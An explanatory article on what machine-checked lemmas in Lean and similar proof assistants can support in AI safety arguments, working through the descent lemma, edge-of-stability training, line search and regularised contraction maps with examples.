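# Machine-checked lemmas in AI safety arguments: what they can and cannot support

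## What does a proof assistant check, and what does a safety argument need?

A machine-checked lemma is a mathematical statement whose proof a computer program, called a proof assistant, has verified step by step. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to confirm difficult theorems, and engineers use them to confirm that software meets its design. Some of the theorems proved in these systems concern the algorithms that train machine-learning models. For example, a theorem might guarantee that a training step lowers the model's error under certain conditions. Someone arguing that an AI system is safe may want to cite that theorem, but its value as evidence depends on what the program checked and what the argument needs.

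### Training as repeated updates

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters; large models have billions. To train it, the developer picks a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a language model the loss is high when the model gives little probability to the word that actually comes next. The developer's code then changes the parameters in small steps to bring the loss down. The gradient supplies the direction. It is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter, and it points the way in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the parameters the opposite way:

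θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇f(θₖ)

Here θₖ stands for the parameters after k updates, f for the loss and ∇f(θₖ) for the gradient at the current parameters. η is the step size, which practitioners usually call the learning rate.

An example with one parameter and the loss f(θ) = θ² shows why the step size η matters. At θ = 3 the slope is 6. With η = 0.1, the update gives θ = 2.4, and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. With η = 1.5, the update jumps past the minimum to θ = −6, and the loss rises to 36. This is why theorems about training nearly always include a condition on the step size.

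In real training, developers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of data, and they mostly use elaborations of the plain rule. They also often add regularisation, a penalty that grows as the parameters move away from zero or some other reference point, such as their values before a further round of training. The rule keeps its form, but f now stands for the loss plus the penalty, so each update also pulls the parameters slightly back towards that point.

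### What the kernel checks

A proof assistant can't work with this rule until someone writes it in the assistant's language. The Lean tutorial explains that, in formal verification generally, one must describe hardware or software in mathematical terms before proving anything about it. The user writes definitions (what a gradient is, what counts as an update), then the formal statement, which is the theorem written in the assistant's language, and then a proof.

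Few people write out such a proof in full. Most use tactics, small programs that fill in the routine steps by producing pieces of proof in Lean's core language. A small component called the kernel then checks the result. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing except check proofs, and it rejects any faulty proof a tactic produces, so a bug in a tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. Rocq's manual describes the same division and calls it the de Bruijn criterion, the principle that the code people have to trust should stay small however large the rest of the system grows. Kernels can have bugs too, but they are small enough for other people to write independent versions.

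Users also build on earlier work. Lean's main mathematical library is Mathlib, and Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026) reports that it has 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, and 770 contributors. Its coverage is uneven. In *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to prove in Lean how fast gradient descent converges. They found that Mathlib's treatment of convex functions made little use of gradients, so they had to prove many of the standard facts themselves before starting on the algorithm.

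### How to read a formal theorem

A Lean theorem can be very short. The one below, with the names changed, comes from LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*:

```lean
theorem chain {P Q R : Prop} (h₁ : P → Q) (h₂ : Q → R) : P → R :=
  fun p => h₂ (h₁ p)
```

In words, the theorem is that for any propositions P, Q and R, if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R. The two items in round brackets, h₁ and h₂, are the hypotheses, which the theorem assumes and does not prove. The conclusion is between the last colon of the first line and ":=". The second line is the proof, which takes a proof p of P, applies h₁ to get a proof of Q, then applies h₂ to get a proof of R.

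The theorem assumes h₁ and h₂ and does not prove either. Let P be "the developer used a small step size", Q "the training loss is low" and R "the model is safe to release". The theorem still holds, because it holds for all propositions. But anyone who wants to use it to conclude that an actual model is safe must first establish h₂, that a low training loss implies safety, and the kernel's check of the theorem does not help with that.

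Theorems about training have the same shape and more hypotheses. One result that Li and colleagues proved bounds how far gradient descent with a fixed step size can still be from the lowest possible loss after k updates:

f(θₖ) − f(θ*) ≤ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / (2ηk)

where θ* is a point of lowest loss and ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the starting point to it. The right-hand side shrinks as k grows, so the loss closes in on its minimum. The theorem assumes that the loss has a gradient everywhere and that the gradient changes no faster than a fixed rate L, the smoothness constant. It also assumes that η is positive and at most 1/L, and that the loss is convex, which means roughly that its graph is a single bowl with no separate valleys.

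In the Lean version, the theorem itself lists only the convexity and the upper limit on η. The remaining conditions are in a separate definition of a gradient descent run, so a reader who looks only at the theorem will miss them. They are still stated explicitly, though. The same paper notes that statements in ordinary language often leave out assumptions people regard as trivial, which a formal statement has to include. Formalisation can also expose unnecessary assumptions. The proof of this bound never uses the fact that θ* is a minimum, so the inequality holds for any comparison point.

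### Axioms and "sorry"

Proofs rely on earlier theorems, which ultimately rely on axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, the second lets a user pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets a user treat related objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as the same object. Users can add their own axioms, but *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean manual, warns that Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. In the chapter's example, a user declares a falsehood as an axiom and uses it to prove in one line that 2 = 5.

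The placeholder "sorry" works through the same mechanism. To postpone part of a proof, a user types "sorry" in the gap, and Lean fills it with a special axiom that can prove anything. This is convenient in a draft, but in a finished result it means that part of the theorem has no proof. Koomullil (2026), in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, gives the extreme case, where the kernel would accept all the output of a program that answers every request for a proof with "sorry".

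The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out that the editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem even when an earlier lemma it relies on contains "sorry". Some projects restrict which axioms any of their code may depend on. For instance, the *Zero-Axiom Policy* of L4YAML, a software project on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's site, permits the three standard axioms and forbids "sorry" everywhere.

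### Why checking is easier than finding

To check the proof of `chain`, the kernel confirms that h₁ applies to a proof of P and that p is one, then that h₂ applies to a proof of Q and that the previous step produced one. A proof with a million steps takes longer to check, but each step requires the same kind of work. Finding a proof means choosing among endless possible next steps, most of which don't lead to a proof, and no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists. *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* distinguishes checking proofs from finding them for this reason. Automatically proving everything provable is very hard in general, though within limited areas it can be feasible and sometimes easy.

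A proof can therefore come from an unreliable source and still be good. This matters more now that language models write Lean. Rothgang, who lists the Green–Tao theorem on prime numbers among notable AI formalisation projects, thinks AI-generated mathematics is trustworthy only once someone has formalised it, and that a person must still review the definitions. The Lean Language Reference is more cautious and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For the riskiest cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file and that a tool check that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

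### What a safety argument contains

A safety argument starts from a main claim about a system in use. It supports that claim with narrower sub-claims, evidence for each, and reasoning that connects them to the main claim. When engineers set this out formally for a stated use of the system, they call it a safety case.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines, and has just trained it further on new data. The top claim is that the retrained chatbot will not recommend a dangerous dose. The company might offer these sub-claims:

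- The further training left the parameters within a distance r of their old values.
- Models whose parameters are that close give nearly the same answers.
- The old chatbot recommended no dangerous dose in testing.
- The test questions resemble the questions that patients ask.

The reasoning is that if the old chatbot was safe on realistic questions, and the new one answers in nearly the same way, the new one is safe too. A theorem about regularisation could support the claim about distance if its hypotheses hold for this training run, but the claim about similar answers needs measurements or a further theorem about the network itself. "Nearly the same" may also be too weak a condition, since "10 mg" and "100 mg" differ by one character. The evidence that the old chatbot was safe comes from tests, and the claim that the test questions resemble patients' questions depends largely on somebody's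 judgement. If any of these claims fails, the top claim loses its support, however good the proof about distance is.

The same limit applies to Koomullil's patent-analysis system, in which a machine-learning model scores how well a product matches a patent claim and Lean checks part of the computation that follows. The paper compares the result to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but leaves the user responsible for the figures entered. Lean's guarantee covers the steps it checks, not the model's scores.

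### Algorithm, program, deployed system

Even the modest claim that training kept the parameters within distance r can hold at one level and fail at another. At the level of the algorithm, it concerns the mathematical update rule. The theorems of Li and colleagues apply at this level, where the numbers and the gradient are exact. But a computer stores each number to a limited precision and rounds constantly.

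At the level of the program, the claim is that the code that ran implements the rule. Proving this requires a specification, which states precisely what the code must do, a mathematical description of the code, and a proof that the description meets the specification. This is practical for some software. L4YAML reports a kernel-checked proof that each of its functions eventually finishes, which was possible because the functions are written in Lean. Developers of large models mostly write their training code in other languages, outside any proof assistant.

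A claim about the deployed system is about what happens when patients use the chatbot. That depends on what they type, the software around the model, and what counts as a dangerous dose for a person of a given age and weight, none of which appear in the update rule.

Correctness at one level does not guarantee correctness at the next. Even if the theorem about the rule is correct, the code may have a plus sign where there should be a minus sign. Correct code can still produce a chatbot that gives bad advice, because the model learned that advice from its training data.

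### Four questions for any checked lemma

1. Is the proof valid? A machine can settle most of this. The project has to build without errors, the build has to include the file with the theorem in it, and the list of axioms should show nothing beyond the standard three.

2. Does the formal statement mean what its description says? No kernel can settle this, because the description is in ordinary language. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can easily write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, although it is not the Riemann Hypothesis at all. A user can even redefine the natural numbers, so that a statement only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The guidelines therefore ask that a Lean expert be able to confirm the match between the statement and the claim. A lemma named `training_is_safe` deserves the same inspection.

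3. Are its hypotheses true of the system? Anyone who applies the convergence bound above to a particular model has to show that the model's loss is convex and that the step size stayed at or below 1/L. In the worst case nothing at all satisfies the hypotheses, as when a theorem assumes a step size both above 1 and below 0. Such a theorem is vacuous: it is valid, any conclusion follows from it, and it tells the reader nothing about any system.

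4. Does its conclusion bear on safety? A lemma can pass every other test and still be beside the point. The convergence bound is about the loss, and the loss measures how well the model fits its examples. Whether a model with a low loss will also keep a patient from harm is the hypothesis h₂ of the small theorem above, and someone has to argue for it separately.

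## What does the descent lemma prove, and does it apply to neural networks?

The descent lemma gives a condition under which one step of gradient descent must lower the loss. Most theorems about how fast gradient descent converges start from it. The proof is short and undisputed. The lemma applies to a neural network only if the network's loss satisfies the main hypothesis, which limits how sharply the loss can curve.

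### Deriving the lemma

The lemma assumes that the loss f is L-smooth. This is the smoothness condition from the earlier convergence bound, written out in full:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Suppose the parameters move from x to y in a straight line. If the gradient stayed constant on the way, the loss would change by exactly ∇f(x)·(y − x), the slope times the distance. The gradient does change, but only so much. After a fraction t of the journey the parameters have moved a distance t‖y − x‖, so the gradient differs from its starting value by at most Lt‖y − x‖. The error in the constant-gradient estimate therefore grows at a rate of at most Lt‖y − x‖². Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives a total error of at most (L/2)‖y − x‖², and so

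f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

In a gradient step, x is θ and y is θ − η∇f(θ), so y − x is −η∇f(θ). The middle term becomes −η‖∇f(θ)‖² and the last becomes (Lη²/2)‖∇f(θ)‖². Together they give the descent lemma:

f(θ − η∇f(θ)) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(θ)‖².

The factor η(1 − Lη/2) is positive when η is between 0 and 2/L. A step of this size must lower the loss unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L. Above 2/L the inequality still holds, but it allows the loss to rise.

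Take f(x) = 5x². Its gradient is 10x, so L = 10 and the threshold 2/L is 0.2.

| Step size η | New value of x | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5x | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −x | 1 |
| 0.25 | −1.5x | 2.25 |

With η = 0.05, each step cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value. With η = 0.25, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side, so the loss grows without limit. The lemma's inequality is an equality for this function, so the lemma would be false with any threshold above 2/L.

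### From one step to many

Fix a step size below 2/L and write c for η(1 − Lη/2). Rearranged, the lemma for step k is

c‖∇f(θₖ)‖² ≤ f(θₖ) − f(θₖ₊₁).

Adding these inequalities for the first T steps cancels every loss on the right except the first and the last. If the loss can never go below some value f_low (zero, for most losses in machine learning), the sum of the squared gradient norms is at most (f(θ₀) − f_low)/c. The smallest of T numbers is no larger than their average, so

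min ‖∇f(θₖ)‖² ≤ (f(θ₀) − f_low) / (cT), with the minimum taken over the first T steps.

For example, if L = 10, η = 0.1 and the loss starts at 5, the squared gradient norm must be at most 0.1 at some point in the first thousand steps.

A small gradient means only that the loss is nearly flat at that point. For example, f(x) = cos x is L-smooth with L = 1 and reaches its highest value at x = 0. The gradient there is zero, so gradient descent started at that point never moves, and the bound still holds. Training can also stop in a poor local minimum when a much lower one exists elsewhere. As with the earlier convergence bound, even the lowest possible loss would not show that the model is safe.

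### The lemma in a proof assistant

Li and colleagues proved the general inequality for f(y) in Lean. Their proof reduces the problem to one variable by following the loss along the line from x to y, and then applies a form of the mean value theorem. The theorem has two hypotheses about the loss:

```lean
(h₁ : ∀ x₁ : E, HasFDerivAt f (f' x₁) x₁)
(h₂ : LipschitzWith l f')
```

The first hypothesis requires f to be differentiable everywhere. The second is L-smoothness, with the constant written as l instead of L. Neither requires convexity, so the lemma covers losses with many local minima.

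Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster proved the many-step version in Isabelle (*Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL*, 2025). They wrote gradient descent as a short program that loops until the gradient norm is at most a chosen ε, then proved that the program stops and bounded the number of steps it needs. Their proof for non-convex losses uses the cancelling sum above. It assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding error.

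Stronger conclusions require stronger assumptions. All the theorems in the table assume that the loss has a gradient everywhere, is L-smooth, and has a lowest point θ*.

| Theorem | Further hypotheses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Non-convex gradient descent, Bryant and colleagues | η is exactly 1/L | The program reaches a gradient norm of at most ε, in a number of steps proportional to L(f(θ₀) − f(θ*))/ε² |
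| Gradient descent under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, Bryant and colleagues | η is exactly 1/L; ‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(θ) − f(θ*)) everywhere, with 0 < μ < L | The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε² |
| Strongly convex gradient descent, Li and colleagues | The loss curves upwards by at least m > 0 in every direction; 0 < η ≤ 2/(m + L) | Each step multiplies the bound on the squared distance to θ* by 1 − 2ηmL/(m + L) |
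| Proximal gradient descent, for a loss plus a penalty h that may have corners, Li and colleagues | The loss and h are both convex; h is continuous; 0 < η ≤ 1/L; θ* minimises the sum | After k steps the sum is within ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/(2ηk) of its minimum |

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality implies that the gradient is zero only where the loss is lowest. That is a demanding assumption for a neural network, and convexity is even more demanding. If any of these theorems applies to neural networks, it is most likely the non-convex one.

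Producing such proofs is getting easier. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that formalised the convergence theory of an accelerated gradient method in 22 Lean files totalling 7,384 lines, which Lean's kernel accepted in 155 seconds. Such automation should make checked convergence theorems common, but it does not make a network's loss L-smooth.

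### Line search: choosing the step without knowing L

In practice nobody hands the developer a value of L. Line search finds a usable step size by trial. Start from a step size α₀ and accept it if the loss falls by at least a set fraction c₁ of what the slope predicts. Otherwise multiply it by a factor γ below 1 and try again. This acceptance test is called the Armijo condition. For a gradient step it reads

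f(θ − α∇f(θ)) ≤ f(θ) − c₁α‖∇f(θ)‖².

For 5x² at x = 1, take α₀ = 0.25, γ = 0.5 and c₁ = 0.1. The first trial fails because it gives a loss of 11.25, above the limit of 2.5. Halving the step size to 0.125 gives a loss of 0.3125, below the new limit of 3.75, so the search accepts this step without having used the fact that L = 10.

Zhang and Shum (2026), in *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean*, proved that this search always finds an acceptable step when the gradient is non-zero and the loss satisfies a first-order approximation property, which follows from differentiability. Lean has no general procedure for deciding which of two real numbers is larger, so their proof about the executable loop assumes that a reliable yes/no test is supplied from outside. Real software would have to implement that test in finite-precision arithmetic.

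Their main result is Zoutendijk's theorem. For steps along the negative gradient, it bounds the sum of all the squared gradient norms, as the cancelling sum did for a fixed step size. It needs the Wolfe conditions, which are the Armijo condition plus a requirement that the slope along the step has flattened noticeably by the end. The extra requirement excludes steps too short to make progress. In Lean the theorem carries these hypotheses:

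- c₁, c₂ and γ lie between 0 and 1, where c₂ sets how much the slope must flatten, and α₀ and L are positive.
- The gradient is L-Lipschitz, which is L-smoothness again.
- The loss has a lower bound.
- The first-order approximation property holds.
- At every point x, the negative gradient is a descent direction.
- The step chosen by the search satisfies the Wolfe conditions at every iteration.
- Every step size is positive.
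- The gradient is non-zero at every iterate.

The search doesn't guarantee the Wolfe hypothesis, because it only tests the Armijo condition. For 5x² at x = 1 with α₀ = 0.001, the search accepts the first trial step, but that step flattens the slope by only 1%. With c₂ = 0.9, the Wolfe conditions require at least 10%, so the hypothesis fails. Anyone using the theorem has to show separately that this never happens.

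The descent-direction hypothesis is a bigger problem because it requires ‖∇f(x)‖² > 0 at every x, including points that training never visits. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the hypothesis excludes every loss that has one, even 5x². In one dimension the theorem is vacuous, because no function meets all the conditions. If one did, each Wolfe step would shrink the slope by at least the factor c₂ and move at most α₀ times the current slope. The iterates would then converge to a point where the slope is zero, which contradicts the hypothesis. The textbook theorem doesn't have this problem. A repaired formal version could require a descent direction only where the gradient is non-zero and let the algorithm stop where it is zero.

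Zhang and Shum had already caught similar mistakes in their earlier drafts. One draft required the smoothness inequality to hold for every positive L, which only a constant gradient can satisfy. Another took the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as an axiom for a norm that does not obey it in two or more dimensions. The kernel cannot detect errors of this kind, so someone has to test the theorem on a simple example such as 5x².

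### Do neural networks have an L?

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and the jump carries over to the slope of the loss. For example, the one-weight loss f(w) = (max(0, w) − 1)² has gradient 0 just below w = 0 and close to −2 just above it. Two points on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close while their gradients still differ by about 2, so no L is large enough. The loss also has no derivative at w = 0, so the first Lean hypothesis fails too.

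Replacing ReLU with a smooth function removes the jumps, but there may still be no L. For example, two weights in sequence, a and b, can give the loss f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)². Its curvature in the direction of a is b², which is 100 when b = 10 and a million when b = 1,000. More layers make this worse. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, note that the local smoothness constant of a network's loss can grow without limit as the parameters grow.

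The lemma does not need a global L, however, because the derivation used the gradient only on the line between the old and new parameters. For a twice-differentiable loss, it is enough that the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, stays below 2/η along that line. Researchers can measure whether it does during training.

### Sharpness during training

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tracked the sharpness throughout training in the setting closest to the lemma (*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, 2021). They kept η fixed and computed the gradient on all the training data at every step (full-batch gradient descent).

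Their main example is a small network with two hidden layers of width 200 and a smooth activation function, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With η = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and then the parameters bounced back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, further each time. At first these swings were too small to affect the loss much, but about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

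On 5x² this would be the start of divergence, but the network recovered. Its loss kept falling over long stretches, with rises along the way, while the sharpness hovered at or slightly above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. When they reduced the step size η from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new threshold, which supports the view that instability had been holding it down.

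They found the same pattern in eleven small architectures, a Transformer trained on text, and three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. But sharpness rose less in wider networks, and with the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, it typically dropped at the end of training.

At the edge of stability, Lη is about 2, so the lemma's factor η(1 − Lη/2) is about zero. The lemma then does not guarantee any progress, and when the sharpness is slightly above 2/η, it allows the loss to rise a little. The lemma is consistent with the network's long-run progress but cannot explain it.

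A developer could satisfy the hypothesis by using a step size small enough to stay below the threshold. Cohen and colleagues estimated how much this would slow training for one of the image networks, a VGG with batch normalisation. With very small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a safe η would have to be below about 0.0009. Training would then take at least 16,622 steps, about fifty times as many as the 329 it took with η = 0.16.

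### Larger models and other optimisers

Developers train large language models differently from the networks in these experiments, using small random batches of data and mostly Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers average recent gradients (momentum) and scale each parameter's step based on the size of its recent gradients (preconditioning). AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

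*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the threshold for Adam as (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ controls how far back the momentum average reaches. With β₁ = 0.9, this is 38/η. This threshold applies to the preconditioned sharpness, and the raw sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned value stays at the threshold. So someone who compares the raw sharpness of an Adam run with 2/η learns little about whether the run is stable.

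*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) notes that the original edge-of-stability results hold mainly for full or very large batches. Smaller batches have a separate stochastic edge, where reducing the batch size alone can destabilise a local quadratic model of the loss.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports evidence of rising sharpness in a model of realistic size, OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from the whole of training. Critical sharpness, a proxy for sharpness that takes little compute to measure, fell quickly at first. It then rose through the rest of pre-training, which covered 4 trillion tokens, and through the stage that followed. This establishes the rise, but a rise alone does not show that the model was at the edge of stability.

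The most direct test for language models came in October 2026. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 100 AdamW runs with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each of over 3,000 checkpoints, they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated further training on that approximation at a range of step sizes. They counted a checkpoint as being at the edge of stability if the simulation diverged at a step size close to the one actually used. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at the actual step size and diverged at 1.2 times that value.

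They often found training at the edge, but not always. With their smallest model, runs with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences spent more of training at the edge than runs with batches of 256. Below a certain batch size, simulations after the early phase stayed stable at every step size tested. Training also left the edge when the step size became small enough, which usually happens near the end of a run. If the step size was cut enough, training did not return to the edge.

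Cai and colleagues found negative curvature in all their settings. After the opening phase of training, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive one. A convex loss has no negative eigenvalues, even small ones, so the convexity hypothesis in the Lean convergence rates is false for these models. Cai and colleagues had to cancel the negative curvature before testing for the edge, because it makes the quadratic model diverge at any step size.

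A descent argument looks more promising for the stable stretches late in training, but the lemma derived above covers only plain gradient descent on the full loss. A claim about AdamW on random batches needs a separate theorem that accounts for noise. The largest model in the study is also about a ninth the size of OLMo-2 7B, so it remains unclear how often much larger runs are at the edge of stability.

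### Attempted repairs

The smallest fix keeps the lemma but replaces the global L with a local bound on sharpness. The user then has to know a bound that holds along the whole of each step and keep η below the resulting threshold. Measurements at checkpoints don't cover the points in between. Cohen and colleagues tried setting the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which keeps the loss falling. A fixed step size of 1 divided by the initial sharpness performed much better, although it often made the loss go up.

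Line search doesn't need a bound because it tests each step directly, but it requires extra evaluations of the full loss, which take a lot of compute on a dataset of trillions of tokens. Once a run is over, the developer can more simply evaluate the loss at saved checkpoints and see whether it fell. In a safety argument about a finished model, the descent lemma would at best predict something the developer can measure. It is more useful before a run, when there is nothing to measure yet.

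#### Generalised smoothness

Generalised smoothness lets the curvature bound grow instead of fixing it at L. In one well-known version, the bound grows with the size of the gradient. Mu and Klabjan object that researchers have supported such conditions mainly by experiment, and that deep networks do not satisfy them. They derive a condition from the structure of the network instead. For a network with D layers, their bound on the change in gradient grows as a polynomial of degree 2D − 2 in the size of the parameters. In the two-weight example above, D is 2 and the curvature b² also has degree 2.

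From this they prove a new descent lemma. The loss falls at every step if the step size is

ηₜ = 1 / [ρ(1 + √f(θₜ))(1 + ‖θₜ‖ + ‖θₜ‖² + … + ‖θₜ‖^(2D−2))],

where ρ is a constant that depends on the network's depth and width, the data and the activation functions. The smallest squared gradient norm over T steps then shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/D) or faster. The theorem needs no limit on width or depth, no special starting point and no assumption that the parameters stay in a bounded region. Earlier results had needed at least some of these.

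The result assumes full-batch gradient descent on a feedforward network with a single output. The activation functions must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and the loss must be smooth as a function of the network's output. A language model trained with AdamW does not meet these conditions because its architecture and optimiser are different and it trains on mini-batches.

The guarantee is also numerically very weak. For four layers of width 512, ρ is at least 2¹¹ × 512 × 4⁵, or about 1.07 billion, so the guaranteed step size is below one billionth. The bound on the squared gradient norm shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Mu and Klabjan replaced the constants in the rule with a tuned number and used random batches. Their adaptive step size then outperformed constant ones of comparable size. This result is evidence that the step size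 should shrink as the parameters grow, but the theorem does not cover those experiments.

Generalised smoothness still does not explain the edge of stability. Under the new lemma's conditions, the loss falls at every step, so a run in which the full loss sometimes rises must violate one of those conditions, most likely the one on step size.

#### Descent of a different quantity

Even when the loss goes up and down, a related quantity may fall steadily. Non-monotone line search uses this idea. Zhang and Hager's version compares each new loss with a weighted average of earlier losses, instead of with the latest one, and accepts a step only if the new loss is below that average. Including the new loss then lowers the average, so the average falls at every step even when the loss rises.

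Zhang and Shum formalised this condition, but their prose doesn't match their lemma, which shows why a formal statement is worth reading alongside its description. They write that the rule reduces to the Armijo condition as the weight on past losses approaches 1, but their Lean lemma proves the reduction for a weight of 0. The lemma is right, because with a weight of 0 the average contains only the latest loss.

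Like the Armijo condition, the non-monotone condition has to be tested at every step of a training run. A run at the edge of stability with a fixed step size may or may not satisfy it. Their version of Zoutendijk's theorem also assumes the ordinary Wolfe conditions, which require the loss itself to fall.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) instead models the path of training with the oscillations averaged out. A central flow is a differential equation for this smoothed path, so it can describe steady progress through the ups and downs at the edge of stability. It models full-batch training. The paper leaves a version for random batches, which language-model training would need, as an open question.

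## What does it prove that a regularised update is a contraction?

A contraction is a map that shrinks the distance between any two points to at most q times what it was, for some fixed q below 1. If a training update is a contraction, training approaches the same final parameters wherever it starts, and small errors along the way have a limited effect. Regularisation can turn a gradient step into a contraction if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the loss's negative curvature, but in language-model training the penalty is usually too weak.

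### The fixed-point theorem

In symbols, a map T is a contraction if

‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ q‖x − y‖ for all x and y, with 0 ≤ q < 1.

For example, T(x) = 0.5x + 1 halves the distance between any two numbers. Applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Starting from 10 gives 6, 4, 3 and so on. Both sequences approach 2, which is a fixed point of T because T(2) = 2.

Banach's fixed-point theorem covers the general case. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly leads there from every starting point. The proof has three steps:

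1. Each application moves the current point at most q times as far as the one before. If the first move has length d, all the moves after step k add up to at most dqᵏ/(1 − q), which shrinks to zero.
2. The points therefore crowd together. If the space is complete, meaning that such a sequence always has a limit in the space, they approach some point x*. T is continuous, so T(x*) = x*.
3. If x and y are both fixed points, then ‖x − y‖ = ‖T(x) − T(y)‖ ≤ q‖x − y‖. Since q is below 1, the distance must be zero.

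The factor q has to be the same for all pairs of points. The map x + 1/x, for x ≥ 1, brings any two points closer together, but it has no fixed point because the factor gets arbitrarily close to 1 as the points get larger.

Lean users don't need to prove any of this again. Mathlib's *Contracting maps* defines `ContractingWith K f` to mean that K is below 1 and f stretches distances by a factor of at most K. The file contains the fixed-point theorem, the error bound from step 1, and a version for maps that contract only on a complete subset that they never leave. It also has a lemma about two maps f and g that differ by at most C at every point. With some type information removed, it reads:

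```lean
(hf : ContractingWith K f)
(hx : IsFixedPt f x) (hy : IsFixedPt g y)
(hfg : ∀ z, dist (f z) (g z) ≤ C) :
dist x y ≤ C / (1 - K)
```

Only f has to be a contraction. These theorems are about maps in general, so anyone applying them to training has to prove `hf` for a training update.

### When a penalty makes the gradient step contract

Suppose the curvature of the loss f (the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives) lies between −ρ and L everywhere. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², where θ_ref is a fixed reference point, increases the curvature by λ in every direction, so the penalised loss has curvature between λ − ρ and L + λ.

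Now take one gradient step from x and another from y. The two gradients differ by H(x − y), where H is the average matrix of second derivatives on the line between the points. After the step, the difference between the points is therefore (I − ηH)(x − y), where I is the identity matrix. In a direction with curvature h, the step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. This factor is furthest from zero at one end of the curvature range, so

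q = max(|1 − η(λ − ρ)|, |1 − η(L + λ)|).

This is below 1 exactly when λ > ρ and 0 < η < 2/(L + λ). The condition on η is the descent lemma's threshold for the penalised loss, and the condition on λ is new. The table uses ρ = 1, L = 9 and η = 0.1.

| λ | Curvature of penalised loss | q | Difference between two runs after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 9.5 | 1.05 | At most about 11 times the initial difference |
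| 2 | 1 to 11 | 0.9 | At most about 0.5% of the initial difference |
| 12 | 11 to 21 | 1.1 | At most about 117 times the initial difference |

With λ = 0.5, the penalty is too weak to guarantee a contraction. The runs might still come together if they avoid the regions of negative curvature. A smaller step size doesn't restore the guarantee, since η = 0.01 only lowers the bound to 1.005, which is still above 1. With λ = 12, the penalty is strong enough, but the step size is now too large.

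Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved a cruder version that uses only the smoothness constant. Their bound on the factor is 1 + η(L − λ), so λ has to exceed L, which is 9 here, and not just ρ. Their lemma also omits the condition that ηλ is at most 1. For example, a constant loss satisfies the smoothness condition with L = 1. If λ = 4, η = 1 and θ_ref = 0, the update sends θ to −3θ and triples every distance, but the lemma gives a factor of −2. A proof assistant would not accept the lemma without the missing condition.

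### Consequences for a training run

With λ = 2, the penalised loss has a single minimum, which is the fixed point of the update. Two runs with the same data and the same reference point both approach this minimum, however far apart they start.

Real steps are never exact. If each one misses by at most ε, for example because of rounding, the effect of the starting distance still fades, and the errors add up to at most ε(1 + q + q² + …) = ε/(1 − q). With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the parameters end up within 0.1 of the fixed point. If q were 1, a thousand such errors could add up to 10.

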